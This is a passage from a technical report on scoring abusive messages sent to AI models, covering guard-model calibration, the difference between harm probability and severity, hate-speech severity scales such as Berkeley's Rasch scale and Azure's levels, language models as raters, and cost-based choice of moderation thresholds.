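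The result measures how strongly the assistant leans towards refusing, not the probability or severity of harm, so it suits requests like (d) better than statements like (b), where there is nothing to refuse. Message (a) could also distort the result. An apology for a wrong answer naturally begins with "I'm sorry", so an insult might raise the likelihood of refusal openings that start with the same words.

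### Calibration

A probability score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the messages that score 0.8 are harmful, about 30% of those that score 0.3 are, and so on. Researchers usually test the calibration of a guard model's confidence in its verdict. That confidence is 0.9 both when P(unsafe) is 0.9 and the verdict is "unsafe", and when P(unsafe) is 0.1 and the verdict is "safe".

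The table shows an imaginary guard model's verdicts on 1,000 messages.

| Average confidence | Messages | Correct verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 (55%) | 5 points |
| 80% | 200 | 130 (65%) | 15 points |
| 98% | 700 | 595 (85%) | 13 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of messages in each group. Here it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.7 × 13 = 12.6 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. This model is overconfident because its confidence is higher than its accuracy in every group.

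Liu and colleagues measured ECE for nine guard models, six of which can classify users' messages. The last two columns of the table below show how much ECE depends on the messages. ToxicChat, described earlier, is the collection of real messages to the Vicuna chatbot.

| Guard model | Average ECE, seven datasets | ECE on ToxicChat | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 19.8% | 4.4% to 33.8% |
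| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 14.5% | 7.6% to 33.4% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 8.2% | 8.2% to 59.4% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 20.5% | 8.0% to 50.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 15.9% | 12.2% to 34.7% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 11.0% | 9.0% to 68.1% |

WildGuard has the best average but the second-worst result on ToxicChat, which is the closest of the seven datasets to an ordinary chatbot's traffic. In the datasets that Liu and colleagues plotted, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. The study left out commercial tools such as Perspective and OpenAI's because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

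Newer work still finds calibration errors, though smaller ones. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested four guard models and six general-purpose models on the same items from seven safety datasets. The guard models had an average ECE of 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, whose average ECE of 8.75% is the lowest in its comparison. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers there, have less reliable confidence scores.

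Developers can reduce overconfidence fairly easily with temperature scaling. They divide the gap between the logits by a number called the temperature, which they choose to fit a set of labelled messages. With a temperature of 3, a gap of 2.2 shrinks to 0.73 and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.68. The best temperatures for Hu's general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It didn't change the verdicts or the order of the messages.

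A well-calibrated model can still be poor at detecting harm. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items. About half the items in Hu's datasets were harmful, as in Perspective's reference data, so an operator with mostly harmless traffic would need to measure calibration again on its own messages.

Some scores are too extreme for temperature scaling to help much. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that outputs only a label with one that reasons in words first. Temperature scaling reduced the label-only model's expected calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, probably because its reasoning had already determined the label. Adjusting the threshold would therefore change almost none of its decisions.

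Even perfectly calibrated probability scores don't measure how severe the harm is. If 100 messages score 0.9 and 90 of them are harmful, the scores are calibrated whether those 90 are mild insults or calls for murder.

### A probability read as severity

Researchers, like casual readers, mistake the probability that a message is toxic for the severity of its toxicity. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) analysed 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated social network, to test whether people who get approval for hateful messages go on to write more of them, and more extreme ones. The study measured extremity with Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. The paper correctly describes Detoxify's score as the probability that a message is toxic, but then describes the scale as running from 0, "no toxicity",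 to 1.00, "extreme toxicity".

In the GitHub discussion of Detoxify, a user asked whether the scores were probabilities or measured how toxic the text was. The answer was that they were probabilities, like Perspective's.

Two of Markowitz and Taylor's examples show the difference between probability and severity. A message calling a named person "a lyin POS" scores 0.84, while "Catch them and throw them all in prison" scores 0.51. The first is more obviously toxic, but the second, a call for mass imprisonment, is arguably more extreme.

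The confusion affects what the study can conclude. Among comments, upvotes on a person's hateful messages predicted a higher average Detoxify score over the following week and month. That average could rise if the person wrote more messages that were clearly but mildly rude, and none that were more extreme. The result is evidence about how often people write toxic comments, but only weak evidence about how extreme those comments become.

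To check their list of hate terms, Markowitz and Taylor had GPT-4o rate 1,000 messages from 1 (no hateful words) to 6 (dehumanising language that recommends violence). Rating a larger sample on this scale would have tested the prediction about extremity more directly than the measure they used.

Designers who know that a score measures the probability of harm sometimes still use it as if it measured severity. Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) state in a footnote to *Recourse for Reclamation* that Perspective's score is the probability that a text is toxic, not how offensive it is. Their experimental chatbot let users decide whether to see replies that scored between 0.35 and 0.7, and blocked anything higher. They intended the upper threshold for graver risks, such as legal liability. But a reply that creates a legal risk in polite language could score below 0.35 and reach the user unfiltered.

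### When probability and severity go together

Defenders of probability scores can argue that the distinction between probability and severity rarely matters, because severe messages are usually blatant. A call for murder draws objections from more raters than a sarcastic remark does, and is easier for a classifier to recognise. If so, a probability score is an adequate substitute for a severity score and takes less work to produce.

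Good evidence supports part of this. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compiled 988 assistant replies with severity labels from level 1, the mildest harmful level, to level 4. The table shows the share that three guard models flagged.

| Guard model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
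| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

Detection rises steeply up to level 3 and barely changes between levels 3 and 4, so these models are much more likely to flag a severely harmful reply than a mildly harmful one. The pattern may differ for users' insults, because these replies were written by assistants on subjects including weapons, privacy and hate.

The scores themselves separate the levels poorly. For Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard, the average probability of "unsafe" was above 0.9 at every level. Those averages presumably cover only replies that the models flagged, since Llama Guard 3 flagged just a tenth of level 1. Yin and colleagues also tested 279 queries that each had several replies of different severity. The order of the probabilities did not match the order of severity for 56 queries (20%) with Llama Guard 3, 70 (25%) with MD-Judge and 80 (29%) with BingoGuard.

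A system can therefore reasonably use probability in place of severity when it only has to separate grave messages from harmless ones. Probability works poorly for choosing among replies to messages the system has already flagged, because most of those messages have scores close to 1. Temperature scaling would spread the scores out but keep them in the same order.

Severely harmful messages that contain no offensive words, like (d) and (e), can also get a low probability score. Hu gives the example "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which OLMo-2-7B classified as harmless. A message can also get a low score because the guard model's policy doesn't cover that type of harm. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed about half of the harmful items in Hu's test.

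Some services now report probability and severity separately. The newer version of Google Cloud's moderation model can return both a confidence and a severity for the same category. AssemblyAI, a speech-to-text company, gives each label three probabilities that add up to 1, one for each severity level (*How do content moderation severity scores work*). For example, a message might be 10% likely to be low severity, 20% medium and 70% high.

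A score's name is not enough to tell whether it measures the probability or the severity of harm. AWS's *Score definitions* describes a "severity score" in Amazon's Bedrock service with six values from 0 to 1. AWS says the score is a property of the content, not the model's certainty, but defines it as how strongly the content matches a category such as insults or hate. A mild but unmistakable insult could match the insult category perfectly and so get a high score. Before relying on such a score, an operator can run messages like (a) and (e) through the service and check which scores higher.

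## Scales that rank offensive text by severity

To measure severity, developers need a scale from mild to grave. They can ask many people detailed questions about example messages and turn the answers into a number for each message. They can also write a description of each level and train a classifier to assign the levels.

### A scale from ten questions

The Measuring Hate Speech scale, from the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known scale built from people's answers. For *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) had 11,143 American crowd workers rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The researchers chose many comments that an early model had scored as very hateful or as friendly to a group, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common hate is on those sites.

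Each worker rated 26 comments. For each one, the worker named the groups it was about and then answered ten questions. Nine of them asked about the comment's sentiment and whether it:

- was disrespectful to the group;
- insulted the group;
- humiliated the group;
- ranked the group as inferior;
- attacked or defended the group;
- dehumanised the group;
- called for violence against the group;
- called for killing a large number of its members.

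The Berkeley researchers wanted to place each comment on a continuous scale, so they split hate speech into ten questions. Most offered five answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the tenth asked whether the comment was hate speech under a given definition. The xList-Hate checklist also splits hate speech into ten questions, but it uses the answers to reach a yes-or-no verdict.

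About four people rated most comments, so the simplest method, averaging their answers, would make a comment that happened to get strict raters look worse than an identical one with lenient raters. Kennedy and colleagues therefore used a Rasch model, a statistical method with a long history in exam scoring. In an exam, a student's chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. If examiners mark the answers, it also depends on how strict the examiner is. On the Berkeley scale, the comment takes the student's place and its severity takes the place of ability.

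### How the Rasch model works

In its simplest form, every question has a yes-or-no answer and the model is a single equation:

log-odds of "yes" = comment severity − item difficulty − rater leniency

The odds of "yes" are the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no", and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of "yes", and positive log-odds mean "yes" is more likely than "no". The three terms on the right have these meanings.

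- Comment severity is how hateful the comment is. The model has to estimate this number, and it becomes the comment's score.
- Item difficulty is how severe a comment must be before raters tend to answer "yes". It is low for "Is this insulting?" and high for "Does this call for mass killing?"
- Rater leniency is how reluctant a particular rater is to answer "yes". Researchers in this field usually call it the rater's "severity", which is confusing because a high value means that the rater flags less.

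The table works through some examples. To get from log-odds *x* to a chance, divide e^x by 1 + e^x.

| Comment severity | Item difficulty | Rater leniency | Log-odds | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

The top two rows have the same comment and question, but a stricter rater raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 73%. In the third row, a harder question lowers the strict rater's chance of "yes" to 27%. A much more severe comment brings the chance back to 50%, even with the more lenient rater.

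The researchers have only the answers, so a program searches for the severities, difficulties and leniencies that together make those answers most likely. It can separate a rater's strictness from a comment's hatefulness only if different raters judge some of the same comments, so Kennedy and colleagues gave every worker six comments from a shared reference set. If a worker rates the shared comments more harshly than others do, the program lowers its estimate of that worker's leniency and gives less weight to the worker's harsh answers on other comments.

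For questions with more than two answers, the full model applies the equation to each step up, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", and also subtracts an extra difficulty specific to that step.

In a Rasch model, a strict rater and a lenient one should give different answers to the same comment, as long as each is consistent. Low agreement between raters, which developers often treat as a sign of bad data, can therefore reflect differences in strictness. Kennedy and colleagues removed raters whose answers were of poor quality, but not those who were merely strict. A single leniency score can't describe a rater who is strict about some kinds of comment and lenient about others. However, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, found only small differences of this sort between white raters and raters of colour.

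### What the two ends mean

Kennedy and colleagues planned the scale with eight levels, from support for genocide down to support for the group. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, gives the scores of example comments. The table shows every level except counterspeech, which lies on the friendly side of neutral.

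| Level | Meaning | Score of one example |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide | Supports killing all or many members of a group | 2.69 |
| Violence | Threatens or supports violence against members of a group | 2.55 |
| Dehumanisation | Compares a group to animals, insects or disease | 1.51 |
| Hostility | Attacks a group with slurs, insults or other hostile language | 1.18 |
| Bias | Expresses prejudice against a group | 0.90 |
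| Neutral | Mentions a group without harm | −0.50 |
| Supportive | Expresses respect, pride or solidarity | −2.99 |

The lowest scores on the scale indicate active support for a group, and zero has no special meaning. UC Berkeley's description of the public dataset, *Measuring Hate Speech*, suggests treating scores above 0.5 as hate speech, scores below −1 as counterspeech or support, and scores in between as neutral or ambiguous.

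A scale with a friendly end can separate messages that might get similar toxicity scores. In the supportive example, the writer mentions being bisexual and offers to listen to anyone who needs a friend. Message (f), in which a user proudly applies a reclaimed slur to themselves, is similar and should also score low. Message (a), the insult to the assistant, does not fit because the scale's questions are about groups of people.

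The scale has eight levels, but Kennedy and colleagues interpret its 94% reliability as enough to distinguish only five or six groups of comments.

An operator can't ask four people about every message, so Kennedy and colleagues trained language models to predict the score from the text. The best one predicts the answers to the ten questions and converts them into a score with the Rasch equation. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with human raters' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. Perspective's toxicity score correlated at only 0.66 and its identity-attack score at 0.42, which is further evidence that a probability score is a rough guide to severity. Predicting the ten answers was barely more accurate than predicting the score directly, so the main advantage is that a moderator can see which answers raised a score.

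The average error was 0.85 points, more than the 0.61-point gap between the dehumanisation and bias examples in the table. Some of the error must come from the human scores, most of which are based on about four raters each. An operator could still use the predicted score to tell a call for violence from a neutral remark, but shouldn't rely on it to tell neighbouring levels apart.

### Language models as raters

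Many developers now use language models to label examples instead of paying people. A Rasch model can measure how lenient these language models are. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave nine language models the ten Berkeley questions about 70 reference comments, each of which had more than 200 human ratings. They fixed the comments' severities and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people's answers, to put each model's leniency on the same scale as people's.

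The table lists the models from most to least lenient. The last column shows each model's chance of answering "yes" when a rater with zero leniency has a 50% chance of doing so.

| Model | Leniency | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 63% |
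| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 78% |

All nine models were stricter than the median human rater. GPT-5.4's ratings were the closest to people's, and Llama 3.3, the oldest and least capable of the nine, was by far the strictest. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more lenient (correlation 0.52), so newer models' ratings may be even closer to people's.

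Replacing one rater model with another therefore has much the same effect as moving the threshold. If an operator ignored leniency, every comment would look 1.09 points more hateful when rated by Llama 3.3 than when rated by GPT-5.4. An operator who has measured both models' leniency can correct for most of that difference.

A single correction won't fully account for the models' strictness, because it depended on the question. The models were especially likely to answer "yes" to the general question about hate speech, but on dehumanisation, violence and genocide they were generally more lenient than their overall strictness would predict. About 65% of people thought a comment telling an immigrant, with a swear word, to learn the language was dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. People and models agreed that a comment about disabled people was violent, but 75% of people and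 only one model also called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol think models interpret the severe questions more literally and apply "hate speech" to almost any negative language near the name of a group, perhaps because of their safety training.

Operators should therefore expect false alarms if they ask a model only "Is this hate speech?" If they ask only about the most severe harms, the model may miss more cases than human raters would.

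The wording and subject of a task also affected the answers:

- *Order of the questions.* Putting genocide first and sentiment last made most models more lenient. The effect was statistically significant only for the four least capable. For GPT-OSS, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by almost half.
- *Separate prompts.* Asking each question in its own prompt changed most models' leniency only a little, but MiniMax became much stricter, moving from −0.40 to −1.03.
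- *Target of the comment.* In a larger test with 5,990 comments, all nine models were stricter than expected about comments on Muslims, and most were stricter about comments on Jewish people. They were generally more lenient about comments on gay people, so two equally hostile messages could get different levels because of the group they attack.

The models could agree closely and still measure severity poorly. They largely agreed on which comments called for violence, but they used the five possible answers to that question in a disordered way, so "strongly agree" did not reliably mark a more severe comment than "agree". The same happened with the questions on dehumanisation and genocide. The researchers had already reduced these questions to two answers for human raters, and a developer who uses models as raters would probably do well to ask them as yes-or-no questions too.

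All the comments came from social media, and they were largely in English. The study doesn't show how strict these models are with messages that people send to an assistant.

### Microsoft's levels

Operators who don't want to build a statistical scale can use a service that has written descriptions of its severity levels. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety checks text and images for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and rates each separately. For text, the levels run from 0 to 7. The table summarises the levels for hate.

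| Level | What it covers | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmless uses of words such as "hate" | "I hate cats." |
| 1 | Sensitive subjects without bias, as in news or statistics | A statement that police should not kill or mistreat Black people |
| 2 | Positive descriptions of groups, and insults unrelated to identity | "I hate you." |
| 3 | Prejudice and stereotypes | "I don't like [identity group] because they are all so aggressive." |
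| 4 | Insults and slurs aimed at a group | "All [identity group] are ugly." |
| 5 | Dehumanisation, claims of inferiority and denial of atrocities | A claim that a historical event with many victims is a fraud |
| 6 | Calls for action against a group, including violence | A demand to send a group "back to the gas chambers" |
| 7 | Praise for or preparation of hate crimes, and recruitment | Praise for the mass murder of an "inferior race" |

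An operator can also ask for a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges each odd level with the even one below it. Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, instead names its four levels safe, low, medium and high.

Microsoft's detailed lists put a slur at level 2 if a research paper, a dictionary or a news report quotes it directly, and at level 4 if a writer aims it at a group. In Foundry, Microsoft rates quoted slurs "low", not "safe". Level 2 is the closest match for the worker in (c), who is reporting a supervisor's words. Level 2 also covers people who talk about their own group without meaning to attack it, as in (f), and insults that don't target an identity group, as in (a).

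Three quite different messages could therefore all get level 2. The shorter scale merges levels 2 and 3, so stereotypes get the same score as those messages. This may matter little by default, because the filter for text models in Microsoft's model catalogue acts only at medium severity and above. If an operator lowers the setting to "low" to catch stereotypes, the filter will probably also flag the worker's request for help.

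The lower levels don't form a clear order of harm either. Level 2 includes both praise for a group and "I hate you", and it ranks above neutral news reports at level 1. On the Berkeley scale, praise for a group is at the opposite end from hate.

Several levels can fit the same message. Message (b), "People from [country] are stupid", could be a stereotype (level 3), an insult to a group (level 4), or a description of a group as mentally inferior, which Microsoft lists under level 5. Foundry's definitions also overlap for personal insults. "I hate you! You are so stupid." is an example of low severity, but medium severity includes insults to individuals, and high severity includes offensive and vulgar language aimed at specific individuals. Microsoft's guide doesn't report how often the classifier assigns the right level, so operators need to test it on their own examples.

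Microsoft defines severity by the consequences of showing the content. That suits a public post or an assistant's reply, but it is a poor fit for a message that only the assistant receives. The hate levels also don't describe requests for bigoted jokes, such as (d).

### BingoGuard's levels

BingoGuard's four severity levels for an assistant's replies come from written rubrics, or sets of level descriptions. Yin and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each of 11 topics, including hate, profanity, violent crime and self-harm, with a level 0 for safe replies in all of them. Seven considerations guided the rubrics:

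- whether the reply means to educate or to do harm;
- whether it discusses, explains or endorses harmful behaviour;
- whether it affects one person or a group;
- whether the harm depends on the context;
- whether it reports facts or gives opinions;
- whether it warns against the harm or supports it;
- whether it is graphic.

The table summarises the rubrics for the two topics closest to abusive language.

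| Level | Hate and discrimination | Profanity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral mentions of groups, statistics, educational material | Educational discussion of bad language |
| 2 | Prejudice and stereotypes | Swear words and slang |
| 3 | Insults and slurs aimed at a group, dehumanisation | Insults to an individual |
| 4 | Promotion of discrimination, hate crime or violence | Insults to an identity group |

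Yin and colleagues drew partly on Microsoft's guide, and much of their hate rubric uses the same wording. Level 1 corresponds roughly to Microsoft's levels 0 and 1, which most operators would consider harmless. This helps explain why Llama Guard 3 flagged only about a tenth of BingoGuard's level 1 replies. Many of the replies it didn't flag were arguably not misses. The researchers left level 1 replies out of the data for BingoGuard's safe-or-unsafe decision because including them had worsened the model's performance on other test sets.

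Levels aren't equivalent across topics. An insult to one person is level 3 under profanity, while a stereotype about a whole group is level 2 under hate. Microsoft ranks the stereotype above the insult. A slur aimed at a group could be level 3 under hate or level 4 under profanity, so the level may depend on which topic the system chooses.

Assistants normally refuse to write hateful text, so examples at every level were hard to find. The researchers produced them in stages.

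1. They collected harmful requests from public datasets and further trained a language model on 300 harmful replies, so that it would answer the requests.
2. Other models rewrote each answer in four versions, one for each level.
3. People checked the rewrites against the rubrics and kept between 273 and 502 for each level.
4. The researchers used part of this set to train separate generators for the four levels, and the generators wrote many more replies. The generator that wrote a reply determined its level in the training data.
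5. They trained BingoGuard, which has 8 billion parameters, on 54,897 examples. These were 35,575 user requests and 16,722 replies with safe-or-unsafe labels, plus 2,600 replies with severity levels.

People checked the levels of the 988 test replies. The table gives F1 scores for choosing the right level, averaged over the levels.

| Model | F1 for severity level |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 44.2 |
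| GPT-4o, five examples | 54.3 |
| BingoGuard trained only on severity | 69.3 |
| BingoGuard, full training | 78.4 |

The full model did somewhat worse on level 1 (73.0) than on levels 3 and 4 (about 81). Learning to separate safe from unsafe text clearly helped it judge severity. But a version without severity training detected harmful replies about as well as the full model, scoring 78.9% against 79.2% on BingoGuard's own test set and slightly higher on three others. The paper's abstract claims that severity levels significantly improve detection, but this comparison doesn't support that.

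The 78.4 is probably higher than an operator would get on real traffic. The test replies came from the same rewriting process as the generators' training examples, so both probably share a style that real replies lack. Raters also disagreed about the levels. On 200 replies with at least three raters each, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The larger limitation for choosing a reply is that BingoGuard grades severity only in the assistant's text and labels a user's message just as safe or unsafe. An operator who wants a severity level has to let the assistant draft a reply and grade the draft before showing it. This could work well for (d), because ten demeaning jokes should get a high level and a refusal should get level 0. It doesn't help with (a), because a calm answer to an insult is safe however vicious the insult was.

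### Grading insults and personal threats

ConvAbuse, the dataset of conversations with three older chatbots, includes an early severity scale for abuse of the bots themselves. Cercas Curry and colleagues wanted more detailed labels than "abusive" and "not abusive". Their dataset contained more sexual aggression than other common datasets, and much of that aggression was directed at the bots' personas. A hate-speech scale would be a poor measure of it, because none of the ten Berkeley questions mentions sexual aggression and Microsoft grades sexual content separately from hate speech. Existing detectors had F1 scores below 90 on the dataset, so detection also had room for improvement.

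An operator could ask a language model to rate how serious a message is, without giving it a rubric. *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) seems to offer strong support for this. The study compares the advice that people and language models give to someone who has received an abusive comment online. To find suitable comments, the researchers had GPT-4o rate 50 from 1 ("not at all serious") to 7 ("extremely serious"). Later, 604 people each rated the severity of one comment, and their ratings agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o's, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.97 out of 1.

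However, those people saw only six of the 50 comments. Three were mild ("You are a loser", "You are an idiot" and "Get lost") and three were severe ("Go kill yourself", "I hope you die soon" and "You deserve to die"). Almost anyone would rank the second three as more severe. The researchers had selected the six from the comments that GPT-4o classified as mild or severe, and left out those it classified as moderate.

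Choosing comments of extreme severity also raises the ICC, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between comments rather than from disagreement between raters. Suppose half the comments have a true severity of 2 and half have 7. The variance between comments is then 6.25, and if disagreement adds a variance of 0.2, the ICC is 6.25 / 6.45, or 0.97. If the severities are instead 3.5 and 4.5, the variance between comments is only 0.25, and the same disagreement gives an ICC of 0.25 / 0.45, or 0.56.

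The result shows that GPT-4o can tell an insult from a death wish, but not that it can rank the messages in between, where a gate makes most of its difficult decisions. None of the six comments mentioned an identity group. Sachdeva and Boudol's 70 comments are a better test because they cover the whole Berkeley scale. Average agreement between a model and the median human answer ranged from 0.70 for the general hate-speech question to 0.92 for the question about respect, on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Models can thus grade severity reasonably well, but their agreement with people depends on what they are asked to grade.

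### Whether the steps are equal

A rubric sets only the order of its written levels, so the steps between them may differ in size, unlike the degrees on a thermometer. The example scores from the Berkeley scale suggest that the steps between its planned levels are very uneven.

| Step between examples | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Neutral to bias | 1.40 |
| Bias to hostility | 0.28 |
| Hostility to dehumanisation | 0.33 |
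| Dehumanisation to violence | 1.04 |
| Violence to genocide | 0.14 |

Each level has only one example, so the exact differences mean little. The small gap at the top may be partly because the genocide example demands that people be "deported or killed", which is less extreme than demanding only that they be killed.

Uneven steps between levels matter when an operator does arithmetic with them, but not when a gate only checks whether a message is above a threshold, because that only requires the levels to be in the right order. If a system averages the Azure levels of a user's last three messages, two harmless messages at level 0 and a call for violence at level 6 average 2, the same as three messages saying "I hate you", each at level 2. An operator who wants to summarise a conversation would do better to record the highest level or count the messages at each level. A finer scale, such as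 the 0 to 100 score of the guard model FlexGuard, doesn't by itself make the steps equal.

Rasch scores have equal steps in the sense that a one-point increase multiplies the odds of a rater answering "yes" by about 2.7 anywhere on the scale. This equality is in raters' answers, and there is no reason to think each point represents the same amount of harm to the people a message attacks.

The distances also depend on who does the rating. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a separate scale from the language models' answers alone, the comments fell in nearly the same order as on the human scale (rank correlation 0.92), but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart. Models therefore seem to reproduce the human order of severity better than the human distances.

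### Slurs, threats and stereotypes on one line

Ranking a slur, a threat and a stereotype on a single scale means assuming that they differ in the amount of one underlying quality. The Berkeley data give this assumption some support, because answers to all ten questions tended to rise together, with correlations between pairs of questions from 0.31 to 0.93. A comment that calls for violence against a group is usually disrespectful and insulting as well, so one number captures much of what raters think.

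The weaker correlations show that the pattern has exceptions, but a Rasch score does not show them. If the same raters answer the same yes-or-no questions about two comments, an equal number of "yes" answers gives the comments the same score, no matter which questions those were. This follows from the equation. If a comment gets one "yes" from two questions, the odds that it came from the easier question depend only on the gap between the two difficulties, because the comment's severity cancels out. Which question got the "yes" therefore adds no information about severity.

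Suppose raters say that message (e), the calmly worded call to attack families, is negative, attacks the group, calls for violence and is hate speech. They say that a string of slurs is negative, disrespectful, insulting and humiliating. Each message gets four "yes" answers and therefore the same score, although an operator would probably want to treat the call for violence as more urgent. Statistical checks can flag a comment with an unusual pattern of answers, but they don't change what the score means.

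Severity also depends on different factors for different kinds of harm. A threat is worse if the speaker might carry it out. The harm in a slur depends heavily on who says it and to whom, and a stereotype does more damage as more people hear and believe it. Microsoft partly accounts for this by grading violence separately from hate, so (e) would get a level in both categories. But slurs and stereotypes share the hate scale, where an attack with a slur ranks one level above a stereotype. A stereotype that persuades an employer to reject applicants could easily do more harm than a slur typed to a chatbot in private.

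An operator can use a single score and still keep these differences by storing the separate answers next to it. The Berkeley model already predicts all ten answers. A gate could use the overall score for most messages but treat a "yes" to the question about violence as a reason for a different reply, whatever the score.

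## Setting the threshold

An operator with a good harm score still has to choose the score at which the system acts. A lower threshold produces more false alarms and a higher one misses more harmful messages, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### The cost rule

If the score is a calibrated probability, simple arithmetic gives the best threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a message is harmful, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss. Both losses can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one, and correct decisions are taken to cause no loss.

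- If the system acts on the message, for example by refusing, it makes a mistake only when the message is harmless. The expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
- If the system answers normally, it makes a mistake only when the message is harmful. The expected cost is p × M.

Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the system should act when:

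p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. When the probability that a message is harmful is exactly 0.2, acting and answering normally both have an expected loss of 0.8. At 0.1, the expected loss is 0.9 for acting and 0.4 for answering normally. At 0.5, it is 0.5 for acting and 2.0 for answering normally.

The threshold depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, and this ratio can differ between categories. In message (a), the user swears at the assistant over a wrong answer, and refusing to help probably does more damage than ignoring the insult. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.8. For calls for violence like (e), an operator might decide that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.05. Severity therefore affects the threshold because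 it helps determine how bad a miss is.

The damage from a false alarm also depends on the reply. A mild objection to a harmless message does less damage than a refusal, so a system that chooses among several replies needs several thresholds.

A rough estimate of how much worse it is to miss an insult than to raise a false alarm is often good enough, though nobody can measure this exactly. Changing the estimate from 4 times as bad to 5 times only moves the threshold from 0.20 to 0.17.

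### Scores that break the rule

The rule works badly if the score is not a real probability. Suppose only 5% of the messages scoring 0.2 are harmful. If acting on a harmless message has a loss of 1 and answering a harmful one normally has a loss of 4, acting on 100 of these messages gives a total loss of 95, while answering them all normally gives a total loss of 20.

The right threshold can be far from the one in the formula. Perspective's developers normalised its scores on data in which half the comments were toxic. An operator could correct a score of that kind for an assistant that receives 50 harmful messages in every 1,000:

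1. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.
2. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1 in the assistant's traffic. To reach odds of 0.25, a message needs a score that is 0.25 × 19 = 4.75 times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones.
3. In the half-toxic data, that score is 4.75 / 5.75, or 0.83.

The operator should set the threshold at 0.83. At 0.2, the system would act on some messages that have only a 1.3% chance of being harmful.

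OpenAI's moderation scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities" either, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*.

The formula is meaningless for a severity score, so an operator using one has to choose the mildest level it will not let through.

A more laborious method works for any score that tends to be higher for harmful messages. The operator labels a sample of its own users' messages, counts the false alarms and misses at each possible threshold, weights each kind of error by how serious it is, and picks the threshold with the lowest total. Finding enough harmful examples is difficult. If 0.9% of messages are hostile, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about nine.

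### When hostile messages are rare

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 messages, 90 of them hostile. That is 0.9%, the rate of mistreatment that Zeng and colleagues estimated for a public collection of chatbot conversations. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

- Correct flags: 90 × 0.90 = 81.
- False flags: 9,910 × 0.05 = about 496.
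- Precision: 81 / 577 = about 14%.

About six of every seven flagged messages are harmless. A person who sends 20 harmless messages a day would set off a false alarm about once a day.

The same detector looks much better on a typical test set, where half the messages are harmful. The bottom row below uses the rate of profanity, insults and threats aimed at the assistant in Zeng and colleagues' data.

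| Hostile messages in 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 90 | 81 | 496 | 14% |
| 13 | 12 | 499 | 2% |

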